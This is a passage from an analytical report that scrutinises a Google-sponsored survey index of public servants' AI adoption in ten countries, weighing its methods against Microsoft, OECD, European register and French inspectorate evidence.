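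France and Germany do seem to lag behind Japan in investing in AI tools. In Japan, 44% of respondents said their organisation had invested in them, compared with 30% in Germany and 27% in France. Sampling error would not normally produce differences from Japan this large, but it could explain the gap between France and Germany. Investment evidently does not guarantee that staff feel able to use the tools, however. About 80% of Japanese public servants said they did not feel confident using AI, and they were much less confident than Germans.

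France differs from the other two mainly in its lower optimism, which is 10 points below the UK's and 13 below Germany's. Both gaps are larger than their margins of error. French public servants were also 12 points less likely than British ones to have received training. The 3-point difference in optimism between Germany and the UK could easily be due to chance. So could any difference in confidence between them, since the UK's share of confident respondents could be almost as high as Germany's 62%.

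British public servants appear no surer than French ones about what they may use AI for. About two in five British respondents were unsure, compared with just over a third of the French. The UK still scores ten points higher than France on empowerment, so its advantage must come from other questions in that dimension, such as whether leaders give clear direction and whether the existing rules strike the right balance.

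## Whether the survey supports the report's explanations and advice

Public First also uses the survey to explain why some countries score higher than others and to advise governments. It argues that ambition alone achieves little, and that the leading countries score higher because their public servants have clear rules, effective tools, relevant skills and everyday systems with AI built in.

The argument is appealing because governments control most of these conditions. They can buy licences, pay for training and tell officials what they may do with AI, though they can't order them to be curious about it. The argument also explains why some countries have plenty of AI strategy but use AI little. Public First describes the UK's agenda as ambitious and driven from the centre, yet finds that British staff mostly take up AI out of curiosity and with help from colleagues.

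The conditions are supposed to reinforce one another. Enthusiasm stalls if people have no tools, and tools without clear permission go unused or create risks. As evidence, Public First compares respondents who have high and low scores on a dimension:

| Dimension | Answer | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Confident using AI | 91% | 45% |
| Empowerment | Leaders give clear direction on AI | about 77% | 3% |
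| Enthusiasm | AI use rose over the past year | 86% | 27% |
| Enthusiasm | Satisfied with their job | 67% | 36% |
| Embedding | Benefit from AI in advanced or technical work | 61% | 17% |
| Embedding | AI saved them over an hour (aged 55 and over) | 58% | 16% |

These gaps are very large. The gap among older staff is the most persuasive, because it can't be explained merely by organisations with a lot of AI employing younger people. Among staff with at least ten years' service, too, 81% of those with high education scores find AI easy to use, nearly double the share among those with low scores. If better systems and training caused these differences, governments could expect large benefits from providing them.

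### Why the comparisons do not establish causes

The index site refers to high-empowerment "workplaces", but Public First scored individuals. The label therefore describes people who gave favourable answers about rules and leaders, and two clerks in the same office could be in opposite groups. Public First does not say where it set the cutoff between high and low or how many people were in each group.

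Public First also explains the 91% in two ways, attributing it to countries with clear guidance and backing in the summary, but to workplaces in the discussion of empowerment. According to the summary, 82% of the same group are optimistic about AI. The three advanced adopters average 86% on optimism, and including South Africa, which has the next highest empowerment score, lowers the average to 80%. No obvious set of countries gives 82%, so the 91% almost certainly describes individuals with high scores, wherever they live. If so, it isn't evidence about national policy, as a result about countries would have been.

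Some of the gaps result from the way Public First formed the groups. Suppose a score counts the yeses to four yes-or-no questions, and everyone answers by tossing a coin. On any given question, 80% of people with three or four yeses will have said yes, compared with 20% of people with one or none. That is a gap of 60 points, even though the answers don't affect each other.

Clear direction from leaders is part of Public First's definition of empowerment, so the gap of 77% to 3% mostly reflects how Public First sorted people. The gap in confidence, 91% to 45%, also partly follows from the definition, though to a lesser extent. General confidence in using AI counts towards education, but empowerment includes confidence that one's use of AI is permitted, and ITIF describes empowerment as a whole as "confidence and support to use AI in daily work".

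Public First concludes that enthusiasm "drives uptake", but using AI could instead make people enthusiastic. The enthusiasm score covers positive experiences with AI, and Public First asked respondents whether AI had ever saved them over an hour or done something unexpected but helpful. Only people who have used AI can truthfully say yes, so the low-enthusiasm group must contain many people who have never used it, and their use cannot have risen. Employers may also write rules and buy licences because many of their staff already use chatbots.

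People's jobs could produce the same pattern. A policy analyst who works with documents all day is more likely than a prison officer to have an approved assistant and a training course, and to find both useful. Public First publishes no comparison between people who do the same job. Job satisfaction could also produce the pattern, because people who are happy at work may rate their leaders, training and software more highly. Their satisfaction may come before their enthusiasm for AI, although Public First presents it as a result of that enthusiasm.

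Combining ten countries can also make relationships between answers look stronger or weaker than they are, a problem Moss (2026) warns about in *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different*, a paper for the polling company Ipsos. Suppose two countries have equal samples. In the first, 90% of people are confident whatever their workplace's rules, and in the second, 40% are. If 80% of the first country's respondents and 20% of the second's have high empowerment scores, then 80% of the high scorers will be confident, against 50% of the low scorers. The pooled figures would show a gap of 30 points even though clear rules made no difference to confidence in either country.

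Public First could check for this by publishing the comparisons separately for each country. Clear rules and good training probably make some difference, since an official who fears a reprimand will probably use AI less. But the survey can't show how much they help. To measure that, a government would have to introduce guidance or training in some departments before others, ideally choosing at random which go first, and compare what staff did.

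### Shadow AI

Public First's figure of 70% for hidden use covers only enthusiastic AI users in low-enablement workplaces, 64% of whom use personal logins. Public First concludes that gaps in access drive shadow AI. That is plausible, but it gives no figure for enthusiastic users with good access, so readers can't tell whether access makes a difference. Relying on personal accounts also lowers the enablement score, so some people are in the low-enablement group because they use shadow AI.

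India does not fit this explanation well. Over 70% of all respondents there had hidden their AI use at least once, and Public First reports that a similar share had logged in with a personal account. Yet India ranks fourth of the ten countries on enablement, and 63% of respondents there said their organisation had invested in AI tools. Secret use seems to be at least as common across the whole Indian sample as in the group that Public First singled out as a risk. Approved tools may reduce secret use, but keen users apparently keep experimenting with other tools.

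Poor access does not stop most people who use AI in their personal lives from using it at work either. In low-enablement organisations, about two-thirds of them do, while 33% never do. Among all American public servants who use AI personally, 72% also use it at work, according to Public First.

### Habits of answering

In a chart in Public First's factsheets, 95% of Saudi respondents are optimistic about AI in the public sector, as are 83% in India and 80% in Singapore, compared with only 33% in France. Sampling error could not produce the 62-point gap between Saudi Arabia and France. But people in different countries also have different habits in answering survey scales, whatever the subject, which researchers call response styles.

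Moss describes three habits people have when answering surveys: agreeing readily, choosing the ends of a scale and choosing the middle. People in Latin America, the Middle East and parts of Africa and Asia often agree readily, while Europeans tend to give more middling answers. She also reports Ipsos data on whether employees feel proud to work for their company. From most to least proud, the index's ten countries are Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, South Africa, the United States, Singapore, the UK, France, Germany and Japan.

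That is close to the order of the index, although the question has nothing to do with AI. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.82, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Some of this pride must be genuine, and a young workforce or a fast-growing economy could raise both pride and enthusiasm for AI. But an index that measured only a national habit of praising one's workplace would look rather like this one. Singapore is the clearest exception among the high scorers, doing much better on AI than on pride.

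Answering habits can also distort reports of what people do. Tellis and Chandrasekaran (2010), in *Does Culture Matter?*, surveyed 5,569 people in 15 countries and compared their answers with the actual spread of new products. People overstated how many new products they had adopted. Respondents in Brazil and India were the most likely to say yes regardless of the question, those in the Netherlands and Japan were the most likely to say no, and those in Singapore and Italy were the most likely to give answers they thought would look good.

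These habits affected negatively worded questions least. The index has some negative questions, including one about data security and privacy, on which Public First found similar results in every country. Strikingly, such large national differences shrink on a negative question, though worry about data may be universal.

The choice of European countries may matter too. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender roles, cites research in which people in Germany, France and England agreed less readily than people in Spain, Italy and Greece. All three of the index's European countries are in the group that agreed less readily. Adding Spain and Italy might have raised Europe's average even if their governments were no better at using AI.

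The most useful estimate of how much of the gap these habits could explain comes from a study by Jon Puleston and Mitch Eggers of 11,000 people in 15 countries, which Cleveland summarises. The tendency to agree varied by 28% between regions and the tendency to say yes by 47%, with India and China the most positive and northern Europe and North America the least. If these are percentage points, a difference of 28 would account for just over half of the 50-point gap in optimism between India and France.

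There is no matching estimate for Saudi Arabia, but Saudi workers are not unusually positive about everything. In PwC's *Middle East Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025* (2025), 69% of them felt optimistic about their future role, only slightly above the 66% worldwide. Much of the 95% therefore seems to be specific to AI, or to AI in government.

Response styles could plausibly explain up to about half of the largest gaps in optimism. They should affect the composite scores less, because questions about barriers work in the opposite direction and questions about training or investment leave less room for interpretation. Even if response styles explained half of every difference, the three European countries would still trail the five outside the G7 by six or seven points instead of 13.

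Better survey design would reduce the uncertainty. *Lost in translation?*, by Courtright and Pashupati, tested different scales on 20,000 people in ten countries and found that these habits were weaker on seven- and ten-point scales, and on five-point scales with every point labelled. Moss also suggests comparing each answer with others from the same country, though some corrections of this kind can remove real differences along with false ones.

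That approach shows a pattern in the scores that Public First does not mention. Enablement is the lowest of the five dimension scores in all five countries outside the G7, while embedding is the lowest in all five G7 countries. A general habit of agreeing can't easily explain this, because it would raise both scores. Compared with their other answers, Europeans are least positive about how well AI fits into their daily systems. People in the more enthusiastic countries are least positive about approved tools, perhaps because so many of them use their own.

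### Policies in the leading countries

Governments do differ in what they provide, and Singapore is the best example. According to UNDP's *Pairing with AI for Public Sector Impact in Singapore*, a government technical team has rolled out a set of AI tools called Pair since mid-2023. The main one is a secure version of ChatGPT. An article on the news platform Magzter reports that about 55,000 public officers used it in October 2024, half of them actively, and about 100,000 by May 2025. Singapore has some 150,000 public sector workers, according to GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*, and about 80% of them had used AI at work.

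User numbers like these don't depend on how readily people agree with survey statements. Staff also seem to know the rules. Public First found that 73% of Singaporean respondents were clear about what they could use AI for, and 79% understood what data they could share. Fewer, 58%, knew exactly whom to ask about a problem.

Singapore's private sector is a useful comparison because its employees share the same national habits in answering surveys. The Ministry of Manpower surveyed 2,560 private establishments in early 2026 and found that AI adoption was limited and uneven. Salesforce's *Singapore workers among world's least AI sceptical* (2026) reports that Singapore's desk workers had favourable attitudes to AI but ranked last among 14 countries in daily use. The exact ranking means little, because Salesforce sells AI software and questioned only a little over 1,500 people. But if favourable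 attitudes were enough, Singapore's companies should be using AI widely too. The government's own tools and rules are a likely reason why the public service uses it widely.

Zawya reports that 77% of Saudi respondents said their organisation had invested in AI and 84% had received training, though half said the training was more about compliance than practical skills. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia launches AI readiness index to accelerate government tech transformation* describes how the state's data and AI authority grades agencies on their readiness for AI. The grades give agencies a reason to act, but they may also make employees feel they ought to report success.

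Business statistics suggest that part of the Saudi lead is real. In 2025, 33.1% of Saudi businesses used AI, according to official figures in Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (2026). *The Share of Enterprises Using Artificial Intelligence Tripled Between 2023 and 2025* (Lefebvre, 2026) puts the French figure at 18%, close to the EU's 20%. Differences in how people tend to answer surveys are less likely to distort a company's report that it uses AI than an employee's stated optimism, although the two countries may count businesses differently.

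French companies also lag in using AI, so the French state may not be solely to blame for its staff's reluctance. *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (Mouabbi and Stumpner, 2026) uses a survey of 4,968 companies in 12 euro-area countries and finds significantly lower AI use in France, even after allowing for company size and sector. French companies were less likely than others to complain of a lack of AI skills and more likely to mention concerns about data, privacy and ethics. If public servants share these concerns, training in how to use AI may not persuade them to use it.

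India fits Public First's argument badly. It comes joint second in the index, yet Public First reports that only 29% of respondents there said their organisation had a formal AI policy, with another 32% saying one was in development. India has no consistent national rules for government employees, and some departments ban AI. Public First attributes India's progress to bottom-up enthusiasm, but in the same factsheet it describes Indian guidance as "clear, formalised, and well communicated" alongside an empowerment score of 59. Either many Indian respondents feel authorised to use AI without a written policy, or the score partly reflects a tendency to agree with survey statements.

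South Africa, in fourth place, is a similar case. Public First attributes its position to optimism and rapid recent uptake rather than long-established institutions, and over half of respondents there had started using AI at work only within the past year. So among the four highest scorers, Singapore and Saudi Arabia support the claim that governments get ahead by creating the right conditions, while India and South Africa suggest that a country can score well before those conditions exist.

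### The recommendations and the sponsor

Public First's advice varies little between countries. The factsheets for India, South Africa and the UK list the same five actions, followed by much the same three priorities: clearer permission, more structured training and a route from experiments to wider use. It is hard to see which survey results would have led to different advice.

The next table compares the report's main recommendations with the survey's evidence and with the interests of the sponsor, Google, as a seller of cloud services.

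| Recommendation | Support in the survey | Benefit to a cloud seller |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe harbour" rules that expressly allow low-risk tasks, such as drafting and summarising | Staff who see clear rules are more confident | Indirect, through more use |
| Basic training for all, then courses for each role | Trained staff in the UK more often find AI easy to use | Indirect, through more use |
| Courses from trusted technology providers | No comparison of providers | Direct, if it supplies them |
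| Procurement rules that encourage cloud-based AI | No comparison of cloud and other tools | Direct |
| Trusted providers with high security standards | Half of respondents see data security or privacy as a barrier | Direct, especially for large firms |
| Business-grade AI tools within existing systems | Staff who see AI as well embedded report more advanced use | Direct |
| Controlled spaces for testing, with a route to wider use | No comparison | Indirect |

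The survey gives the most support to the advice on permission and training, which would benefit a cloud seller only indirectly, and provides the least evidence on cloud procurement, which would benefit one most directly. Respondents' worries about data security don't show that they want a large commercial provider. A government could also address those worries by running tools on its own servers or by choosing sovereign AI, which is developed or hosted under national or European control. Singapore's government built Pair with its own staff, although the tool relies on a commercial model.

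Google has an evident interest in this market. *AI could be the key*, a post by Burgess on Google's blog, announced a Google Cloud summit for the British public sector and promoted an earlier survey of 415 public sector workers, commissioned by Google Cloud from the same firm. That research suggested that AI could save the UK public sector up to £38 billion a year by 2030. In another report for Google, Public First said that Google had supplied no additional data and did not endorse the estimates. The index's methodology includes no such statement about Google's role.

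This is a good reason to check the work, but it does not make the findings false. Google's home country scores only 45 on the index, and many people with nothing to sell would also recommend clear rules. A government can publish a page of permitted uses within weeks and change it if problems arise, so even modest evidence justifies trying it. Moving government systems to one company's cloud is much harder to undo, and the survey contains no evidence that this would help staff more than the alternatives.

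## What other surveys and rankings say about the same countries

France's results differ sharply between surveys and rankings. It comes last of the ten countries in Public First's index, yet it scores well above average in the OECD's ranking of digital governments. Microsoft estimates that nearly half of France's working-age population uses generative AI, one of the highest shares in the world. All three results could be correct, because Public First asked public servants about their working lives, the OECD asked governments about their policies, and Microsoft estimated how many people use AI for any purpose.

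### Surveys of public employees and organisations

The consultancy Accenture ran the survey most like Public First's, online in March and April 2025. *Reimagining Public Services in the Age of AI* (Sisto, Darmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that it covered 4,100 frontline public employees in 14 countries, as well as 7,250 residents. Seven of the countries are also in the index: France, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the UK and the United States. If Accenture divided its sample evenly, it surveyed about 290 employees per country, roughly as many as Public First did. But Accenture chose frontline staff, who were a small minority of Public First's respondents.

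Accenture used the research to build an "AI Proactivity Index", which assesses how well governments use AI to anticipate people's needs, support frontline staff and build trust. It published the results with the World Governments Summit, an annual conference that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government hosts in Dubai. The summit's *Getting to the Five-Star Review* (2026) came out on 31 January, shortly before Public First's index. According to Africanews, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore were among the strongest performers.

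This supports Public First's high scores for Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and makes it less likely that an unusual panel or questionnaire produced them. But Accenture and Public First both relied on what people said in online surveys, so a national habit of giving favourable answers could raise the same countries' scores in both indices. The conference's host country also came out as one of the best performers, which is another reason for caution.

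Sisto and colleagues pool the answers from all 14 countries, so their results describe public employees in general. In their survey, 69% expected AI to reduce their workload by automating repetitive tasks, and 65% thought it would help them improve customer service. The share who said they had the right tools and resources fell from 89% in 2022 to 77%. Africanews reports that the share who felt empowered fell from 87% to 73% over three years. But Accenture's 2022 survey covered 3,000 workers in only ten countries, so part of the decline may come from adding countries where staff were already less satisfied.

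Accenture's figures about agencies are less reliable than they look because they are based on the answers of the same 4,100 workers, who may not know what their agency has bought or which courses it runs. From these answers, Sisto and colleagues calculated that 70% of agencies are advanced in implementing AI, but that only 35% are training their workforce accordingly and 28% are getting better results from the tools.

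Capgemini, another consultancy, surveyed 350 public organisations in 2025. Digitalisation World's *Nine in ten public sector organisations to focus on agentic AI* reports that 64% were exploring generative AI or actively working on it. That figure counts organisations that are only considering a chatbot alongside those that have given one to all their staff. Only 21% had the data they would need to train or adapt AI models. Of the executives who answered, 79% named data security as a barrier, compared with about half of the public servants in Public First's index.

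Capgemini's one result specific to Europe is that only 36% of public organisations in the EU felt ready to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Uncertainty about a new law could well make an agency postpone a project, but there is no comparable figure for organisations elsewhere, so this result can't show whether Europe is behind.

A more recent survey, *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026), covers only Scotland. Published on 19 November, it reports answers from 130 people at government agencies, councils, health boards, emergency services, educational bodies and charities. Three-quarters used AI tools that their organisation had approved, and 52% did so at least weekly. Even a random sample of this size would give the first figure a margin of error of about 7 points. The survey came from Futurescot, a news outlet about public-sector technology, whose readers are probably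 more interested in AI than most Scottish public servants.

The Scottish answers are more useful as a check on Public First's explanations. Some 15% of respondents, or 20 people, had approved tools but chose not to use them, so buying more licences would not change their minds. They rated their trust in AI at 1.7 out of 10 on average, against 4.5 for the whole sample, and 16 of them thought that AI was largely hype or that its risks outweighed its benefits.

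Clear rules also seem to do little to stop shadow AI in this sample. O'Sullivan found that 21% of all respondents used unapproved tools for work at least occasionally, as did almost one in five of those who described their organisation's rules as clear and well communicated. A local authority manager said that ChatGPT and Claude were more effective for some tasks than the approved tool, which was nearly always Microsoft Copilot. This fits the widespread secret use that Public First found in India.

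These surveys support Public First about two of its leaders, but they leave the order of France, Germany and the UK open.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product during a given period, whether at work, at school or at home. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which starts from anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's own products and adjusts them for differences in access to computers and in the use of mobile phones.

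These estimates are based on what people did, so a tendency to agree with survey statements can't inflate them. The table compares them with the index. The second half of 2025 is the better period to compare, because Public First ran its survey that November and December.

| Country | Composite score in the index | Used generative AI, second half of 2025 | Used generative AI, first quarter of 2026 |
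|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 66 | below 27.8% | below 30.2% |
| Singapore | 58 | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| India | 58 | below 27.8% | below 30.2% |
| South Africa | 55 | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| Brazil | 49 | below 27.8% | below 30.2% |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 38.9% | 42.2% |
| United States | 45 | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Germany | 44 | 28.6% | 31.1% |
| Japan | 43 | about 19% | 22.5% |
| France | 42 | 44.0% | 47.8% |

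Most of these figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the South African figures come from IT-Online. Italy is last on Microsoft's list of the top 25 countries, at 27.8% and later 30.2%, so countries outside the list must be lower.

In the second half of 2025, France, the UK and Germany came second, third and fourth among the index's ten countries, behind Singapore. France was fifth in the world. Its share has since risen further, to 49.6% in the second quarter of 2026, which put it fourth in the world, according to Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (2026). Saudi Arabia, first in Public First's index, rose from 30th to 25th in the same quarter, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

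The two rankings differ partly because they cover different people. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between AI use and a country's economic output. Microsoft attributes low use in poorer countries to a lack of electricity, internet access and digital skills. An Indian or South African public servant who belongs to an online survey panel already has all three, so these obstacles barely affect the index. Public First therefore compared France with the better-connected part of India's public workforce, while Microsoft compared France with India as a whole.

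The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) says that Microsoft's estimates rest mainly on data from Windows computers and products such as Bing and Copilot, and capture only part of the activity on Apple devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says that coverage is also especially limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, none of which is in the index. The limited coverage of Apple devices matters more here, because iPhones and Macs are popular in the United States, Japan and the UK.

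Surveys suggest that Microsoft may be undercounting AI users in English-speaking countries. In France, The Connexion reports, the research centre Crédoc surveyed 4,415 people aged 12 and over and found that 48% had used AI in 2025, close to Microsoft's 44.0%. In the United States, however, YouGov found that 59% had used AI during 2025, about twice Microsoft's estimate. A British government study found that 73% of the public had used it in the past month, nearly twice Microsoft's figure.

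In these surveys, the UK ranks above the United States and France comes last of the three, the same order as in Public First's index. The surveys don't settle the matter either, because their questions and age groups differed and some people may count an AI summary at the top of a web search as using AI. But they weaken the challenge to the index from Microsoft's figures, which rank France fourth in the world.

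Population figures are also only indirect evidence of AI use in government. Most people who use AI don't work for the state, and an official who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday may never use it at work. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) names France among countries that invested early in "government adoption" and continue to lead. But the share of French people using AI would be the same if nearly all the users were students or employees of private companies.

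Public First and Microsoft rank France, Germany and Japan in opposite orders on AI use. About 55% of the French public servants Public First surveyed had used AI at work, compared with 65% in Germany and 70% in Japan. Microsoft's estimates for the three populations are 44% in France, 29% in Germany and about 19% in Japan. Public servants should have higher rates, because many have desk jobs, Public First's respondents were all online, and the survey counted anyone who had ever used any kind of AI at work. But these reasons apply in all three countries, and to explain the gaps they would have to add 11 points in France and 51 in Japan.

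French people may be keen users of AI at home but have fewer opportunities to use it at work, in both the public and private sectors. A survey of companies in the euro area found unusually low AI use in French firms as well. Alternatively, one of the two sources may be wrong about some countries. It is hard to believe that Japanese public servants are almost four times as likely to use AI as other Japanese people, so error probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

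### Rankings based on policies and government answers

The OECD's Digital Government Index gives France a much better result than Public First does. Each government answers a questionnaire about its digital policies, and the OECD turns the answers into scores from 0 to 1 on six dimensions. The overall score is their plain average. The 2025 edition covers January 2023 to December 2024. In its country note on France, the OECD gives these scores:

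| Dimension | France | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven public sector | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Open by default | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Proactiveness | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Digital by design | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Government as a platform | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| User-driven | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.70 |

France's score rose 0.13 points from the previous edition, which covered 2021 and most of 2022. Most of its lead over the OECD average comes from two dimensions, its use of data and its openness. On the other four, France would average 0.76 and the OECD 0.71, which halves the gap. France is below average on the user-driven dimension, where the OECD recommends more research into what users need and more inclusive design.

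The index also measures the groundwork for digital government. The OECD says it covers strategies, policy levers, implementation practices and monitoring, but not how far particular services have gone digital. A government with a high score may therefore still have staff working with old software.

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) describes the index's separate component on AI. It covers strategies for AI in government and how openly governments drew them up, oversight and ethics bodies, transparency about algorithms, and the extent to which governments use AI in their operations, policymaking and services. France had every item on the list. The OECD names France, Estonia, South Korea and the UK as consistently high performers. Germany and the United States have no scores because they did not take part.

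These results count against the idea that European governments in general are behind. Three of the four consistently high performers are European, and Belgium, Latvia, Norway and Portugal are among the five countries that the OECD credits with significant progress since 2023.

But the OECD's ranking can't be used to test the comparison that produced the headline about Europe. Of the ten countries in Public First's index, only France, the UK, Japan and Brazil answered the OECD's questionnaire, Brazil as a candidate for membership. None of Public First's top four did, so France could be among the best governments in the OECD and still be behind Singapore.

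Official answers can also leave out much of what staff do. Only 64% of OECD countries reported using generative AI in government for any purpose during 2023 and 2024, but in the Joint Research Centre's early 2024 survey, 30% of public managers were using ChatGPT or similar tools. A government that has not approved such a tool has nothing to report, even if many of its employees use one every day.

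The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, from the consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), assesses 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Earlier editions measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, but the 2025 edition measures to what extent a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which includes schools, hospitals and the wider economy. Changes in rank since 2024 may therefore reflect this broader measure as much as anything a government did.

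The United States comes first in this ranking and seventh in Public First's. Iida and colleagues attribute its position to its private companies, research institutions and computing power. These would help any government that wanted to use AI, but they don't provide a clerk with an approved assistant or rules on which documents she may upload to it. Only one of the six pillars concerns adoption in the public sector. Governments score well on it if their policies encourage them to test AI and they deliver services well online, so even that pillar has little to do with how staff feel.

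Rankings of this kind also favour governments that publish a lot. Iida and colleagues acknowledge this problem with China, which rose from 23rd to 8th. They believe its true position is higher still, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. By contrast, the OECD gives France 0.96 for open government data, against an average of 0.53, so anyone scoring countries from public documents will find plenty of French ones.

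### The European register of AI projects

Counting projects avoids some of these problems, because a strategy alone does not count as a project. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre keeps Public Sector Tech Watch, a register of new technology in public administration. Daniel Arias Sierra, a private analyst, downloaded it on 4 March 2026 and found 1,805 AI cases. Arias Sierra's *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration* gives the totals by country. The next table lists those totals and adds approximate rates by population.

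| Country | Recorded AI cases | Cases per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 220 | 2.6 |
| Italy | 201 | 3.4 |
| Netherlands | 169 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 135 | 2.0 |
| Spain | 128 | 2.6 |
| Denmark | 87 | 15 |
| Finland | 87 | 15 |
| France | 80 | 1.2 |
| Estonia | 77 | 56 |

France has barely more cases in the register than Estonia, a country of 1.4 million people. Germany has almost three times as many as France, and the UK about 70% more than France. Relative to population, France and the UK have the fewest cases of the nine countries in the table, and Germany has about as many as Spain. Denmark, Finland, Estonia and the Netherlands have far more per person than France, Germany and the UK, the three European countries in Public First's index. If the register is even roughly right, Public First's choice of countries makes Europe look less active than it is.

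Western Europe accounts for 34% of the recorded cases, Northern Europe (in which Arias Sierra includes the UK and the Baltic states) for 30%, Southern Europe for 28%, and Eastern Europe for only 6%. So a claim that European governments lag would fit Romania, with 14 recorded cases, better than Finland.

However, the register's totals depend heavily on which projects get reported. Its entries link to academic papers, project websites and EU documents, so a project that nobody wrote about is likely to be missing. The register counts a town's chatbot and a national system that handles millions of claims as one case each, and it includes projects that ended years ago. Estonia's total may be high partly because it publicises its digital government, and France's may be low because its agencies seldom submitted their projects. France has a separate inventory of AI products in its administration,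 which is a better source on what the state runs.

For the same reason, the register isn't comparable with the list of 3,611 AI uses that US federal agencies reported for 2025. US agencies must report their uses, so their list is bound to be more complete. Europe's smaller total doesn't show that its governments use AI half as much as US agencies do.

### Which sources agree with the index

| Source | Period | Main result | Compared with the index |
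|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's index, as reported by Africanews | March–April 2025 | Saudi Arabia and Singapore among the strongest | Agrees about these two leaders |
| Capgemini's survey, as reported by Digitalisation World | 2025 | 36% of EU public bodies ready for the AI Act | No ranking to compare |
| O'Sullivan | Published November 2026 | 75% of Scottish respondents use approved tools | No ranking to compare |
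| Microsoft | Second half of 2025 | France 44.0%, UK 38.9%, Germany 28.6% | Agrees about Singapore, disagrees about France and Saudi Arabia |
| Population surveys, as reported by The Connexion | Mostly 2025 | UK 73%, United States 59%, France 48% | Same order for these three |
| OECD, digital government | 2023–2024 | France 0.80, average 0.70; Germany absent | Disagrees about France |
| OECD, AI component | 2023–2024 | France and the UK high; Germany absent | Disagrees about France |
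| Iida and colleagues | 2025 edition | United States first | Disagrees about the United States |
| Arias Sierra | March 2026 | Germany 220 cases, UK 135, France 80 | Agrees that France trails, but puts Germany ahead of the UK |

Microsoft's estimates and the OECD's two measures contradict Public First most clearly about France, but none of them is based on a survey of public servants. Surveys and project counts put France behind the countries it usually compares itself with. Singapore does well on every measure that covers it, while Saudi Arabia's population uses AI less than France's or Britain's. The other sources therefore support Singapore's second place in the index better than Saudi Arabia's first.

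There is much less evidence on Germany. It did not answer the OECD's questionnaire, it ranks in the middle of Microsoft's list of rich countries for AI use among the population, and its lead in the European register shrinks after adjusting for population. The UK's results are more consistent. It scores well on policy and fairly well on population use, and its staff are a little more positive than those in France and Germany.

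### How France can lead on policy and trail on staff experience

Governments can offer training long before most staff have received any. The French state's digital directorate runs a training catalogue and in 2024 added more than 100 online modules on digital skills. Yet two-thirds of Public First's French respondents had received no AI training. Across the OECD, 32 of 36 governments report training programmes to support AI, but only 13 have any on using it in public services. In a survey of whether courses exist, a government counts as a success once it offers one, even if few staff have taken it.

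Twenty of the 36 OECD governments report that they use generative AI to support their staff, but a small trial is enough for a government to report this. The French state, for example, gave its own AI assistant to 10,000 people in a trial. France has several million public servants, so well under 1% of them could have taken part.

The OECD's AI component is also about central government, whereas more than half of Public First's respondents worked for local or regional bodies. A ministry in Paris can adopt a strategy, appoint an ethics committee and publish its algorithms without changing anything in a town hall in Limoges. PwC's *AI governance in the public sector* describes a persistent divide between central and local government, with local administrations often lacking the resources to apply common standards. PwC also finds that countries consistently rank lower on systems and technology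 than on governance, which it attributes to old software, federal structures and incompatible data. Federalism is more of a problem in Germany than in France, but old software and incompatible data could affect either country.

Some of the measures that earn France a high OECD score benefit the public, and staff might not notice them. French law requires public bodies to tell people when a decision about them relies on an algorithm, to explain the algorithm's main rules on request, and to publish the rules of the main tools they use for such decisions. These protections are sensible, but an official who wants to try a new system may see them as extra work. If so, the same law would raise France's OECD score and lower its Public First score. The effect is probably small, because most staff use AI for drafting and searching, not for deciding cases.

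The OECD looked at policies in force by the end of 2024, and Public First questioned staff almost a year later. The delay gave French policies time to reach offices, which should have brought the two results closer together, so it does not help to explain the difference. Unless the survey was badly wrong about French public servants, many of these policies had not changed their daily work by then.

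Attitudes account for some of the rest. French respondents were the least optimistic in the index, and no item in the OECD's questionnaire measured that. A government might do everything the OECD recommends and still employ people who doubt that AI has much to offer them. The UK also scores highly on AI policy but is only five points above France in the index, so good policy evidently doesn't guarantee enthusiastic staff there either.

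France is also poorly placed to find out where its policies stop having an effect. The OECD notes that the French government does not yet systematically compare the costs and benefits of digital projects after they finish, though it is introducing such checks for major ones. Without such checks, ministers will struggle to tell which of their strategies and courses reached the intended staff.

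## What inspectors found inside the French administration

While Public First was surveying French public servants about AI, three state inspectorates were examining which AI tools public employers had given their staff. On 8 September 2025, the Prime Minister's Office asked the inspectorates for finance (IGF), administration (IGA) and social affairs (IGAS) how far AI could raise productivity in public bodies. Cunéo and colleagues conducted more than 120 interviews, sent questionnaires to ministries, local authority associations and health and welfare bodies, and collected information on 13 foreign administrations. They finished their report on 3 April 2026.

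These sources are more reliable than a staff survey for establishing what the state has bought or built, but less so for what staff do with the tools. The inspectors did not rank France against the 13 other countries. The inspectors concluded that a country's progress with AI depends mainly on how digital its public services already are and on a clear division of roles between the centre and individual ministries, which they did not find in France.

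### Many projects, few shared tools

The French government has many AI projects. DINUM, its digital directorate, has listed 141 AI products in 80 government units, and the list is incomplete. Just over half of the listed products date from 2024 or 2025.

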